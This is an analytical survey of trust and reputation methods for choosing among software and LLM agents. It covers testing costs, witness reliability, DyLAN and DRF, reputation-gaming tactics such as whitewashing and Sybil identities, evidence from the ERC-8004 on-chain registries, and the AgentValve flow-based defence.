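The number of trials needed to tell which of two candidates is more reliable grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between their success rates. Detecting a gap half as wide requires halving the random error, which takes four times as many trials. When the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.05, the increase is 3.5 times instead of four because results vary less at a success rate of 0.85 than at 0.80. The level of certainty matters less. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, a 90% chance of ranking the candidates correctly takes 41 trials with each, and a 99% chance takes 135.

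Software agents have an advantage here, since two of them can attempt the same tasks. Neither is then rated lower just because its tasks were harder. In the best case, the weaker candidate fails every task that the stronger one fails, plus some others. The agent choosing between them then needs only about 24 trials with each candidate instead of 68.

### Why small gaps are often not worth resolving

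Suppose a success is worth $1 and a trial costs 10 cents. After the trials, the agent gives 1,000 jobs to the candidate that did better. The table shows the total cost of the trials plus the expected loss from picking the worse candidate.

| Trials with each | Total cost, rates of 0.90 and 0.80 | Total cost, rates of 0.90 and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 20 | $22.60 | $19.80 |
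| 50 | $17.90 | $21.20 |
| 68 | $18.60 | $23.00 |
| 235 | $47.10 | $49.50 |

With the smaller gap, an agent that requires 95% certainty loses twice as much as one that chooses at random. An agent does best with about 20 trials, even though they rank the partners correctly only 68% of the time.

A smaller gap between the candidates takes more trials to detect and reduces the gain on each later job. The number of later jobs needed to justify testing to 95% certainty therefore grows roughly with the inverse cube of the gap. In this example, a gap of 0.10 requires 300 later jobs and a gap of 0.05 requires about 2,100. The agent doesn't know the gap in advance, but a short first round of trials will usually reveal a large one. If the candidates still look alike after that, the agent loses little by picking either.

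This assumes that a trial produces nothing useful. If the trials are real jobs, dividing them equally between the candidates does no worse than choosing at random, apart from the work of checking the results. Confidence-bound rules are designed for trials that are real jobs.

Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, give examples of both large and small gaps in score. They tested nine language models in different roles. On one set of 199 questions, a planner model could pass the work to a second model, which searched for the answer. Testing all 81 combinations cost $51.90. The best combination scored 74%, using Ministral 3 8B, the cheapest model, as the planner and Claude Opus 4.6 as the searcher. Opus in both roles scored 32%, because as planner it often answered from memory without calling the searcher. By the formula above, about six questions would usually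 have been enough to rank these two combinations. The test was worth running because Opus was the strongest of the nine models on its own and an obvious choice for both roles.

Three models, including Opus, tied at 70% on a function-calling test of 200 tasks, and one of them cost 32 times less than Opus. A test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more, so the three may not be equally good. But at that difference in price, only a user who loses a great deal from each failure has reason to test further.

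Hua and colleagues also tried to avoid running every possible test. Their best method, a confidence-bound rule, ran a fifth of them and cost 62–76% less than the full set. On the 199 questions, its picks averaged 73.5%, compared with 74.3% for the best combination.

### How many witnesses to ask

An agent that asks witnesses faces a similar calculation. In *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, Sen and Sajja (2002) consider witnesses that call a candidate either good or bad. The agent knows what share of the witnesses lie, but not which ones. Liars always report the opposite of what they believe. The agent picks q witnesses at random and follows the majority.

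If 30% lie and the population is large, the chance that most of the q witnesses are honest is

Σ C(q, i) × 0.7ⁱ × 0.3^(q − i), summed over every i greater than q/2,

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i witnesses from q. For five witnesses, the chances of three, four and five honest ones are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. A majority of 11 is honest 92% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 95%. A sixth witness would add nothing to five, because it can only turn some narrow majorities into ties.

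Going from five witnesses to 11 takes six more questions and raises the chance of a correct verdict by 8.5 percentage points. This is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict is at least 70 times as bad as having to ask one more question. As the share of liars approaches a half, the number of witnesses needed grows with the inverse square of the honest side's lead, just as the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. For 95% certainty, the agent needs about 65 witnesses if 40% lie and about 270 if 45% lie.

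Sen and Sajja's own formula is for small populations, where fewer witnesses are enough because each liar the agent has already asked leaves fewer among the rest. With 12 liars among 40 agents, 11 witnesses give a 95% chance of an honest majority. In their simulations with 40 agents and a 95% guarantee, the average performance of the chosen candidates held steady until about 16 agents lied. They say that beyond this point the agent would need more witnesses than there are. This cannot be the reason for the decline, because with 16 liars any 33 witnesses must include an honest majority. A likelier reason is that some honest witnesses are mistaken, and when the honest majority is narrow, a few mistakes can make most of the reports wrong.

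The guarantee covers only witnesses' honesty and doesn't account for their mistakes. If honest witnesses judge a candidate correctly 90% of the time, and liars invert judgements that are just as accurate, a majority of 11 is right 87% of the time, compared with 92% if the underlying judgements were always correct. The agent also has to know how many liars there are, and performance in the simulations fell when agents underestimated the number.

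The calculation for large populations also assumes that witnesses' answers are independent. Sen and Sajja acknowledge that witnesses may have seen some of the same jobs. In most of their simulations, 20 other agents watched each job, so one unlucky failure could lower a candidate's rating with half the population. Liars may also work together, or they may answer more readily than honest agents do, in which case they would be overrepresented among the replies even if the agents to ask were chosen at random.

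Even a modest correlation between witnesses' answers makes extra witnesses much less useful. If any two answers have correlation ρ, the average of q answers is only as precise as the average of q / (1 + (q − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 11 witnesses are worth fewer than four independent ones, and no number of witnesses is worth more than five. An agent whose witnesses are correlated should look for witnesses with different experience instead of asking more of the same kind.

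### Buying a report only if it could change the choice

For an agent that just wants a good partner, a report is useful only if it might change the agent's choice. The report's value of information is how much it improves that choice on average. The agent should buy the report only if this value exceeds the price.

Two candidates from the first example illustrate the calculation. B, with 45 successes in 50 jobs, has a beta score of 0.885, and C, with 2 in 2, has 0.75. The agent has 100 jobs to assign and would now give them all to B. An honest witness offers to sell its record of C.

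| Jobs in the witness's record | Result that would change the choice | Chance of this result | Expected gain over 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 successes | 38% | 0.16 successes |
| 10 | 10 successes | 23% | 1.01 successes |
| 20 | 19 or 20 successes | 25% | 1.34 successes |
| Unlimited | a true rate above 0.885 | 31% | 1.85 successes |

Ten successes in ten jobs would raise C's score to 13/14, or 0.929. That is 0.044 above B's score, or 4.4 more expected successes over 100 jobs. The chance of such a record is 23%, so seeing the record is worth about one extra success on average. If a success is worth $1, the agent should pay at most $1.01 for the ten-job record, or one cent if it has only one job to assign.

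This rule differs from the one in TRAVOS, where an agent asks witnesses whenever it is unsure of a candidate's score. An agent using TRAVOS would ask about a candidate with 2 successes in 10 jobs. But even a report of ten straight successes would raise that candidate's score only to 0.59, far below B's, so there is no reason to pay for a report.

The table also shows that a record of one job is worth nothing, because even a success would leave C behind B. An agent that buys evidence one job at a time and values each purchase separately would therefore never start, even though evidence from ten jobs may be well worth buying.

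Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, avoid the trap by assuming that a single purchase reveals a candidate's true quality, as in the last row of the table. The agent gains from this knowledge in two cases:

- The candidate is not the current favourite, and turns out to be better than the favourite.
- The candidate is the current favourite, and turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

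The agent averages the gain over everything it currently considers possible, adds this average to the expected profit from the purchase, and makes the purchase with the highest total. This method overstates how much the agent can learn from one purchase, but it leads the agent to try candidates it knows little about.

Teacy and colleagues tested the method in the ART art-appraisal game against the finalists of the 2006 and 2007 competitions. They added 40 agents that only sold opinions, five of which were very accurate. Over 100 rounds, their agent earned more than 1.6 times as much as any rival, including IAM, which had won both competitions. An agent that used the same model but ignored the value of information came tenth out of 11. The set-up favoured exploration, because there were a few excellent sellers among many mediocre and bad ones. Teacy and colleagues describe their agent only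 as competitive with IAM in games where accurate sellers were as common as mediocre ones. Like IAM, their agent bought no reputation information, so the result concerns only how much direct evidence to buy.

### Learning which source to use

To value a report, an agent needs to know how accurate the source is. In *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information*, Fullam and Barber (2007) have an agent learn from its earnings whether to favour its own experience or other agents' reputations. The agent uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each option earns. They test this with both accurate and very noisy reputations.

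The right balance between reputation and an agent's own experience also changes as that experience grows. If two estimates have independent errors and are equally likely to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination weights each by the inverse of its variance. For a candidate that succeeds about 85% of the time and a reputation score that is typically off by 0.1, the agent should give reputation 56% of the weight after ten dealings of its own and 20% after 50. If the score is typically off by 0.3, it should get only 12% of the weight even after ten dealings. An agent that pays for reputation should therefore buy less of it as its own record grows, unless candidates keep changing.

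*Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems* (Fullam, 2007) adds the price of information to the decision. Its Adaptive Cost Selection algorithm estimates the value of each piece of trust information and compares it with the price. In Fullam's experiments, the algorithm bought the combination that gave the agent the best payoff after costs. Estimates that combined experience and reputation were also more accurate than those based on either alone. In the ART game, Fullam and Barber found that agents that learned their strategies did better than agents with naive ones.

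### Planning a series of questions

Sometimes the most useful question an agent can ask is about a witness rather than a candidate. Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2014), in *A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces*, criticise earlier trust models for querying every witness without considering whether the answers are worth their cost. Their agent plans its questions with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when important facts are hidden. At each step it can ask a witness about a candidate, ask one witness about another, hire a candidate, or hire nobody. Each question has a small cost, and the agent stops asking when further answers are not worth it.

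One of their examples has a single candidate, equally likely to be good or bad, and two witnesses, each equally likely to be truthful or adversarial. On one path through the plan, the agent asks the witnesses about each other four times, and every answer is favourable. The agent then asks one witness about the candidate, is told that the candidate is good, and hires it.

The four questions about the witnesses help surprisingly little. Adversarial witnesses, like truthful ones, tend to vouch for each other, so favourable answers raise the chance that both are truthful only to about 60%. When the agent hires the candidate, it is 63% sure that the candidate is good, compared with 55% if it had asked only the last question. The four questions are therefore worth asking only if their cost is very low.

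In the ART game, this agent earned more than agents with traditional trust models. But planning takes computation. With ten candidates of two possible quality levels and 20 witnesses of three possible types, there are about 3.6 trillion possible combinations. Irissappane and colleagues reduce this work by exploiting the problem's structure. Even so, *A Scalable Framework to Choose Sellers in E-Marketplaces Using POMDPs* (2016) reports that existing methods could not handle even tens of agents. It proposes solving many smaller problems and combining the answers, which works for up to about a hundred agents.

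### Working within a fixed budget

Simpler rules may be enough when an agent has a fixed hiring budget. In *Adaptive Budgeted Bandit Algorithms for Trust Development in a Supply-Chain*, Sen, Ridgway and Ripley (2015) give each candidate a price and rank candidates by average reward divided by price. They simulate a manufacturer choosing among ten contractors with unpredictable delivery times. Each hire costs one unit, and the budget ranges from 50 to 500 units.

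With the smallest budgets, exploring very little worked best, for example by trying every contractor once and then hiring whichever had the best average so far. With larger budgets, it was usually better to use a halving rule, which tries all ten contractors, then the best five, the best three and the best two. The rule picks a favourite after 20 hires but can return to a dropped contractor if the favourite performs poorly.

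Long exploration helped only when the budget was large and the best contractor had close rivals. In that test, the best contractor always took 10 time units, while four good ones averaged 15 and five poor ones averaged 25, all nine with a standard deviation of 20. An agent needs about 43 hires of a good contractor to be 95% sure of ranking it below the best, according to the formula for ranking two candidates with these variances in place of p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). With four such rivals, a budget of 50 is far too small, and the agent does better to accept a good contractor.

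### DyLAN and DRF: paying for ratings among language models

Language-model agents can rate one another's work, but each rating usually takes another call to a model. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes *DyLAN*, a system in which candidates first work together on a preliminary trial and rate each other's answers. The system passes the ratings backwards from the last round to the first, so an agent also gets credit for early answers that helped others later. The agents with the highest totals form the team that does the task. During the task, a separate model ranks the agents and drops the weakest, and work stops early if more than two thirds of them agree.

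On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, DyLAN solved 82.9% with an average of 16.85 model calls per problem. A single agent solved 73.2% with one call. Each additional solved problem therefore took about 163 extra calls. This may be worthwhile for code where mistakes would be serious, but for many tasks it would not be. The comparison also combines the effect of choosing agents with that of having several agents collaborate.

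DRF keeps a reputation from one task to the next, so that later choices can use earlier ratings. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, organise each round as follows:

1. Agents that want the task state their price.
2. A core agent selects a team by reputation, price and a bonus for agents it has seldom chosen.
3. Each member proposes a solution, and the others rate it. Ratings from agents with a high reputation count for more.
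4. If an agent's average rating w reaches a set threshold, its reputation r rises by 0.1 × w × (1 − r). Otherwise, it falls by 0.1 × w × r.

Under the last formula, an agent loses less reputation for worse work. An agent with a reputation of 0.50 drops to 0.475 after a rating of 0.5, but only to 0.495 after a rating of 0.1. According to the text, lower ratings reduce reputation more, so the formula should probably use 1 − w instead of w.

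The printed formula for selecting agents also seems to give more expensive agents higher scores. Without the bonus, and with the weight used in the comparisons with other systems, an agent's score is 0.7 × reputation + 0.3 × cost. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2 scores 0.62, the same as one with a reputation of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9. Since the stated aim is to find reliable and cheap agents, a higher cost should presumably lower the score. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiments used correct versions of both formulas.

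Lou and colleagues tested DRF with pools of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-R1. They created differences in ability by instructing some agents to give precise answers, others to give mediocre ones, and others to be mostly wrong. Each system used three agents from the pool at a time. The results on HumanEval were:

| Agents in the pool | DRF, problems solved | DyLAN, problems solved | DRF, reported cost | DyLAN, reported cost |
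|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.3% | 80.2% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 86.5% | 83.1% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 18 | 92.9% | 88.3% | 0.71 | 0.81 |

DRF also led on logic puzzles, by between 1.5 and 4.3 points. Luck could explain each lead on its own, but DRF was ahead in all six comparisons. Its advantage probably comes from keeping a record of which agents did badly, although Lou and colleagues did not test a version without reputation. DRF and DyLAN both improved with pool size. Larger pools have more able agents to choose from, so this improvement does not mean that DRF rates agents better in them. If 30% of the agents are highly able, a pool of six has about two of them for three places, while a pool of 18 has about five.

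The instructions also made bad agents easy to identify, because a few ratings are enough to tell an agent told to be mostly wrong from an able one. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether DRF could choose between agents with success rates of 0.90 and 0.85, where telling them apart takes many more ratings and the gain is small. DRF also keeps collecting ratings after the choice is clear. An agent that always gets a rating of 0.9 needs 18 rounds to raise its reputation from 0.5 to 0.9, the level at which the core agent admits it to the team automatically. The printed algorithm goes on rating it in every round after that. This would reveal a later decline, but occasional checks might do so with fewer ratings.

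Lou and colleagues drew each agent's cost per task at random and scaled all costs to lie between 0 and 1, so the reported costs do not measure the cost of running the system and cannot reflect how many ratings DRF used. They do not explain the scaling. If the draws were spread evenly over that range, agents picked at random would average 0.5, yet every reported cost is between 0.71 and 0.91. Counting model calls would be more informative. If each rating takes one call, a team of three needs three calls for solutions and six for ratings in every round. A team of five, the size used for the puzzles, needs five calls for solutions and 20 for ratings.

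## Whether scores survive lying and cheap identities

A longer record makes a score more reliable only if the record is genuine. Candidates and witnesses can fabricate evidence, or behave well just long enough to exploit the reputation they gain.

### How scores become corrupted

False praise and blame are the most obvious problem, especially when several witnesses collude. A candidate with 2 successes and 8 failures has a beta score of 0.25, but 20 invented successes would raise it to 0.72. Two defences against such reports are the deviation test, which RAPS also uses, and TRAVOS's check on each witness's past accuracy. Both need honest evidence to compare the reports with.

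A candidate can also mislead others without anyone lying. Suppose agents hire only candidates with a beta score of at least 0.80. After its first three successes, a candidate can fail once for every four further successes and still qualify. If a good job earns it $1 and cheating on a large one earns it $100, it can profit indefinitely by cheating on one large job in every five. It can also build its record in an easy skill and exploit that record in another. A candidate that is about to leave the market has no reason to protect its reputation.

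Agents can also manipulate scores by replacing or multiplying their identities. In whitewashing, a candidate drops a bad record and returns under a new name. Under the beta score, this benefits any candidate with more failures than successes, because a newcomer starts at 0.5. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) points out that models which rely on lasting identities fail in practice for this reason. One party can also run many identities at once, called Sybils, and use them to praise one another or crowd honest candidates out of a list. When identities are easy to replace, other manipulations also become less risky, since an agent that ruins its reputation can start again under a new name.

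### Cheaters that beat well-known models

Designers often test trust models against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five models against sellers that cheat for profit. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used one of these tactics:

- Delay: sell honestly for 45 days, cheat for 15 days before complaints take effect, then switch to new accounts.
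- Re-entry: cheat on every sale, and keep replacing the accounts.
- Value: deliver small orders and cheat on large ones.
- Flooding: offer the same goods through many accounts, without cheating anyone.

An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit and a cheat kept all of it. Buyers discovered a fraud after 14 days and then reported it truthfully to every other buyer, so the models received no false reports.

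The table shows the average attacker's profit as a multiple of the average honest seller's. A multiple above 1 means cheating was more profitable than honesty. In the last column, attackers used delay, re-entry and value at the same time, through separate accounts.

| Model | Random cheating | Delay | Re-entry | Value | Flooding | Three tactics together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 1.2 | 1.4 | 55.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 67.7 |
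| Beta reputation system | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| TRAVOS | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Yu and Singh | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Tran and Cohen's model, which uses only the buyer's own experience, did worst because buyers wanted many different products and seldom met the same seller twice. In Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, sellers deposit "trust units" for each sale and lose them if they cheat.

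Re-entry and flooding beat all five models. The re-entering cheats never delivered, so they could advertise every product, including those they could not supply. If one honest seller competes with nine accounts of the same cheat, a buyer that knows none of them has a nine in ten chance of being cheated. The buyer then learns only to avoid an account that the cheat is about to abandon. The attackers didn't need to know which model the buyers used, because they ran several tactics in parallel and the ones that worked attracted the business.

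TRAVOS did worse than the beta reputation system against every deliberate tactic. It discounts reports from unproven witnesses and limits when buyers ask witnesses at all. Because every witness in this test was honest, these defences only slowed buyers' response to warnings. Kerr and Cohen conclude that defences against lying can do harm when most reports are true.

The market was unusually hostile, since two thirds of the sellers cheated in some way. Kerr and Cohen defend this proportion by arguing that profitable cheating would attract more cheats. Accounts and offers were free and unlimited, which greatly helped flooding and re-entry. Each figure comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen found results varied little between runs.

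Basic Trunits withstood the value tactic because large sales required large deposits of trust units. But it gave every new account some free units, so cheats could get more by opening new accounts. Without the free units, honest newcomers could not have made their first sale.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this conflict is unavoidable when new names are free. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

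If players cannot change their names, a simple rule keeps them cooperating. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player that cheats gains 1 point immediately. If it is still playing in the next round, it must accept −1 instead of 1 before others will cooperate with it again, a loss of 2 points. If a fraction α of players leaves each round, the expected loss is 2(1 − α), which is at least as large as the gain when no more than half the players leave each round.

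The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take a new name and the next player will cooperate with it as a newcomer. A cheat can get any treatment that newcomers get, so newcomers must do worse than established players with good records. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues.

Suppose a tenth of the players are new each round, and established players always defect against newcomers, who must cooperate to earn a good name. An established player that cheats another gains 1 point, but it then has to start again, which loses it about 1.7 points on average. Cheating no longer pays. But 18% of meetings are now between a newcomer and an established player, and the two get 1 point between them instead of 2. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to 0.91, even if nobody ever cheats. (Milder dues would waste less and could still deter cheating in this example.)

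Distrusting newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved would do little to avoid this loss. In a population of 1,000 where each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no mistakes, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable set of strategies achieves much more cooperation than dues-paying does.

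They also give the example of an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, where one member turned out to be an impostor. The group then began checking whether members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

The result also counts against generous starting scores. A starting score of 0.7 worked best for unknown sellers in Sreenivas and Cohen's simulations, but it would give any seller with a lower score a reason to change its name.

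Friedman and Resnick consider two ways of treating newcomers better. An entry fee makes new names expensive, but excludes people who would gain little from taking part. A certificate provider could instead give each person a single identifier for each market, without revealing who they are, so that someone who cheated could not return under another name. For software agents, the identifier would presumably have to belong to the owner, since an owner can copy a program at will.

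### Which scores resist fake identities

Starting newcomers at a disadvantage deters whitewashing, but it does not stop established identities from praising one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether a better formula could prevent this. Traupman summarises their result as a proof that every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which agent is which. Examples include a plain average and a version of EigenTrust that starts by trusting everyone equally.

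Suppose a market has agents A, B, C and D, and A has the highest score and D the lowest. D creates a fake copy of the market, with identities A′, B′, C′ and D′ that rate one another exactly as the real agents do. A and A′ have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric formula has to give them the same score. D now controls an identity that ties for first place. The only symmetric scores that avoid this problem never rank one agent above another, which makes them useless.

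A formula can tell A from A′ only if it starts from particular agents. EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted agents, so the proof does not apply to it, but that does not make it Sybil-proof. In the earlier four-agent example, R scored 0.18 with the help of its accomplice S. Without S, and with R's trust returning to the pre-trusted agent P, R would score 0.09, so R could double its score by inventing S.

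Scores based on maximum flow give stronger protection. Each agent gives every partner it trusts a link with a limited capacity, and a candidate's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the choosing agent. Suppose agent A gives B a capacity of 10 and C a capacity of 5, while B gives candidate X a capacity of 6 and C gives X a capacity of 8. Six units can reach X through B and five through C, so X's score is 11. If a cheat M has only one link from an honest agent, with a capacity of 2 from B, its score is 2. M can create a thousand identities that trust it without limit, but no more than 2 units can flow from A to any of them.

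This protection has several drawbacks:

- Scores depend on who is asking, so agents cannot share a single ranking.
- An agent that nobody in the network trusts has a score of zero, however good it is.
- A narrow link limits the score of an honest candidate behind it, even if hundreds of customers there are satisfied.
- Each of M's thousand identities can have a score of 2. The limit applies to their combined business only if the system deducts capacity as agents use it.

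*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol with a proven limit on the damage each malicious user can do. An honest user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user, so the average loss per interaction falls as users interact more.

### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest body of field evidence comes from ERC-8004, the standard for public agent registries, which went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. It defines three of them:

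- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime", and may link to evidence.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. It was not yet in use on the main networks by mid-May.

Any account except those of an agent's owner and operators can leave feedback on that agent, but the owner can get around this rule by using another account. The registry's summary function returns the plain average of all records that match the reviewers and labels the caller selects.

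*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, including over 173,000 agents and 155,000 records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
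| Records with no proof of payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback if these records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The averages are of little use even if every reviewer is honest, because they mix ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and agents' revenue in dollars. The average of a rating of 80 and a revenue of $1,600 is 840, which means nothing. Averaging only records with the same label does not always help, because reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for ratings on both scales.

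The averages are also easy to manipulate, since the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent averages 99.9 across 1,552 records, and one extreme value could reduce that to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, a single top rating would lift the median agent's average above 90. Submitting a rating costs between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

The standard makes proof optional, so a review without it may still be genuine. The researchers therefore looked for payments, and found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind used by x402, a payment protocol for agents. The others may have paid in some other way or used a free service, but nothing in the records shows that they dealt with the agents they rated. Citing a payment was not a sign of honesty either. On Base, 92.6% of the records that cited one came from flagged reviewers, the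 same share as among records with no evidence.

### What the funding flag can and cannot show

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, and somebody usually has to send it. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funds back to their source. They flagged several reviewers as a coordinated group if their funds led back to the same account. They ignored funds from smart contracts, which often serve many unrelated users.

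This method could flag honest reviewers. A cryptocurrency exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of customers from one ordinary account, so two customers who have never met would appear connected. The researchers do not say that they excluded such accounts. A company that gives new customers a little currency would also make them appear connected. Tracing funds back through several accounts makes accidental connections more likely. The method also misses coordinated reviewers whose funds have no visible common source. Applying it to a random sample of ordinary accounts would show how often it connects people by chance.

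Other evidence suggests that much of the feedback really was coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the total. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each gave the top score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. (The flag itself would have missed this group, because its funds came from a contract.)

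Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found a similar concentration without tracing any funds. Among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, one account wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records. But Liu warns that such patterns do not prove malice. Many records carried labels such as "liveness", and a service that automatically checks whether agents are online would also produce many similar records.

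Removing the flagged records lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, counting only agents that still had some feedback afterwards. The flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain therefore gave lower scores than the others, which does not look like false praise. The largest group of them gave most agents the same score of 70, which looks more like an automatic process than an attack on rivals.

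It is also unclear how much harm the feedback did, because the study did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on it. The market was still tiny. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only $0.70. The exact share of fake reviewers remains uncertain, but an agent choosing a partner in May 2026 had little reason to trust these averages.

### Possible repairs

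In the standard's defense, it leaves scoring to other services by design. Its specification warns that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and requires callers to name the reviewers they want to include. If an agent includes only reviewers it trusts, its score is no longer symmetric, and Cheng and Friedman's result does not apply. But the agent first has to know some reviewers it trusts, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the expected services for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Any later scoring service would also have to work with the same feedback.

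Using a median instead of an average would limit the effect of extreme values. Suppose an agent has ratings of 60, 65, 70 and 75. A fake rating of one million would raise the average to about 200,000, but the median only from 67.5 to 70. But five fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100. Rated agents had an average of only two to seven records each, so a few fake ratings would be enough to outvote the honest reviewers.

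The researchers also recommend limiting each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit per account would encourage manipulators to open more accounts, so they propose a limit per funding group. This brings back the problem of shared funders, because thousands of honest customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote.

A third repair is to accept feedback only from accounts that have paid the agent. The registry would have to check the payment itself, which is difficult at present. Of 669 records on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to payments into the same shared holding account, which do not identify the agent being paid. A manipulator could also pay its own agent and get the money back. If the marketplace kept 5% of each payment, a fake $10 purchase would cost the manipulator 50 cents, much more than the present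 fee. Weighting ratings by the amount paid would require manipulators to make large fake purchases, but also give wealthy customers more influence.

### AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, take a different approach, published in October. They accept that fake identities will exist and limit how much money honest agents can lose to them. Their system uses the flow idea, with capacities in units of money:

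1. An agent that wants to pay another must find one or more paths of trust links to it with enough free capacity for the whole payment.
2. A smart contract checks the paths, makes the payment and reserves that amount of capacity on every link along them.
3. If the payer is satisfied or neutral, the contract releases the capacity for later payments. If the payer reports a bad result, the capacity is gone for good.

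Suppose honest agents have extended only two links, each with a capacity of $10, to a cheat and its fake identities. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these identities must use one of those links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. The cheat can't raise this limit by adding identities and links on its own side. Reserving capacity also solves the problem of many identities with small flow scores, because all their payments draw on the same $20.

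A malicious buyer could try to block honest trade by paying through honest agents' links and then reporting bad results. But to get a path into the honest part of the network, it must first pay honest sellers and report that it was satisfied. Zhang and colleagues also limit path length. With at most four links per path, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers lets it destroy at most $3 of capacity between honest agents. In their tests, specially constructed attacks reached this limit but did not exceed it.

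Tests of a prototype used a network based on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026, along with artificial data. Losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 fake identities. Approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents, which is negligible for a $100 job but a serious expense for an agent that charges a few cents per request.

AgentValve still has to assume that a set of "TrustRoots" is honest. These play much the same part as EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. A new provider pays one of them a fee for its first link, so providers that cannot afford the fee stay out. A cheat can also do honest work until other agents extend it larger links, and then take as much as those links allow. The system caps this loss but cannot prevent it. Free capacity also doesn't show which of two candidates does better work, so the choosing agent needs other evidence to rank them.

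## What happens as the number of agents grows

By May 2026, the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains listed over 173,000 agents, far more than any one agent could try. A larger population offers more candidates, but it also leaves less evidence about each pair of agents, increases overhead, and makes the best candidate harder to find. Too much work can also go to the same few candidates.

### Evidence thins out

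Suppose each of 1,000 agents has handed out 100 jobs, spread evenly over the others. Each agent has then given an average of only 0.1 jobs to each candidate, and has no experience with about 90% of them. Telling a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 takes about 68 jobs with each candidate, so an agent relying on its own experience would need to hand out nearly 700 times as many jobs.

The next table shows how much evidence is available about a given candidate if every agent hands out 100 jobs. A known witness is an agent that has hired the candidate and that the choosing agent has hired before.

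| Agents | Own jobs with the candidate | Known witnesses | Outcomes in a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 | 18 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 40 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.10 | 100 |

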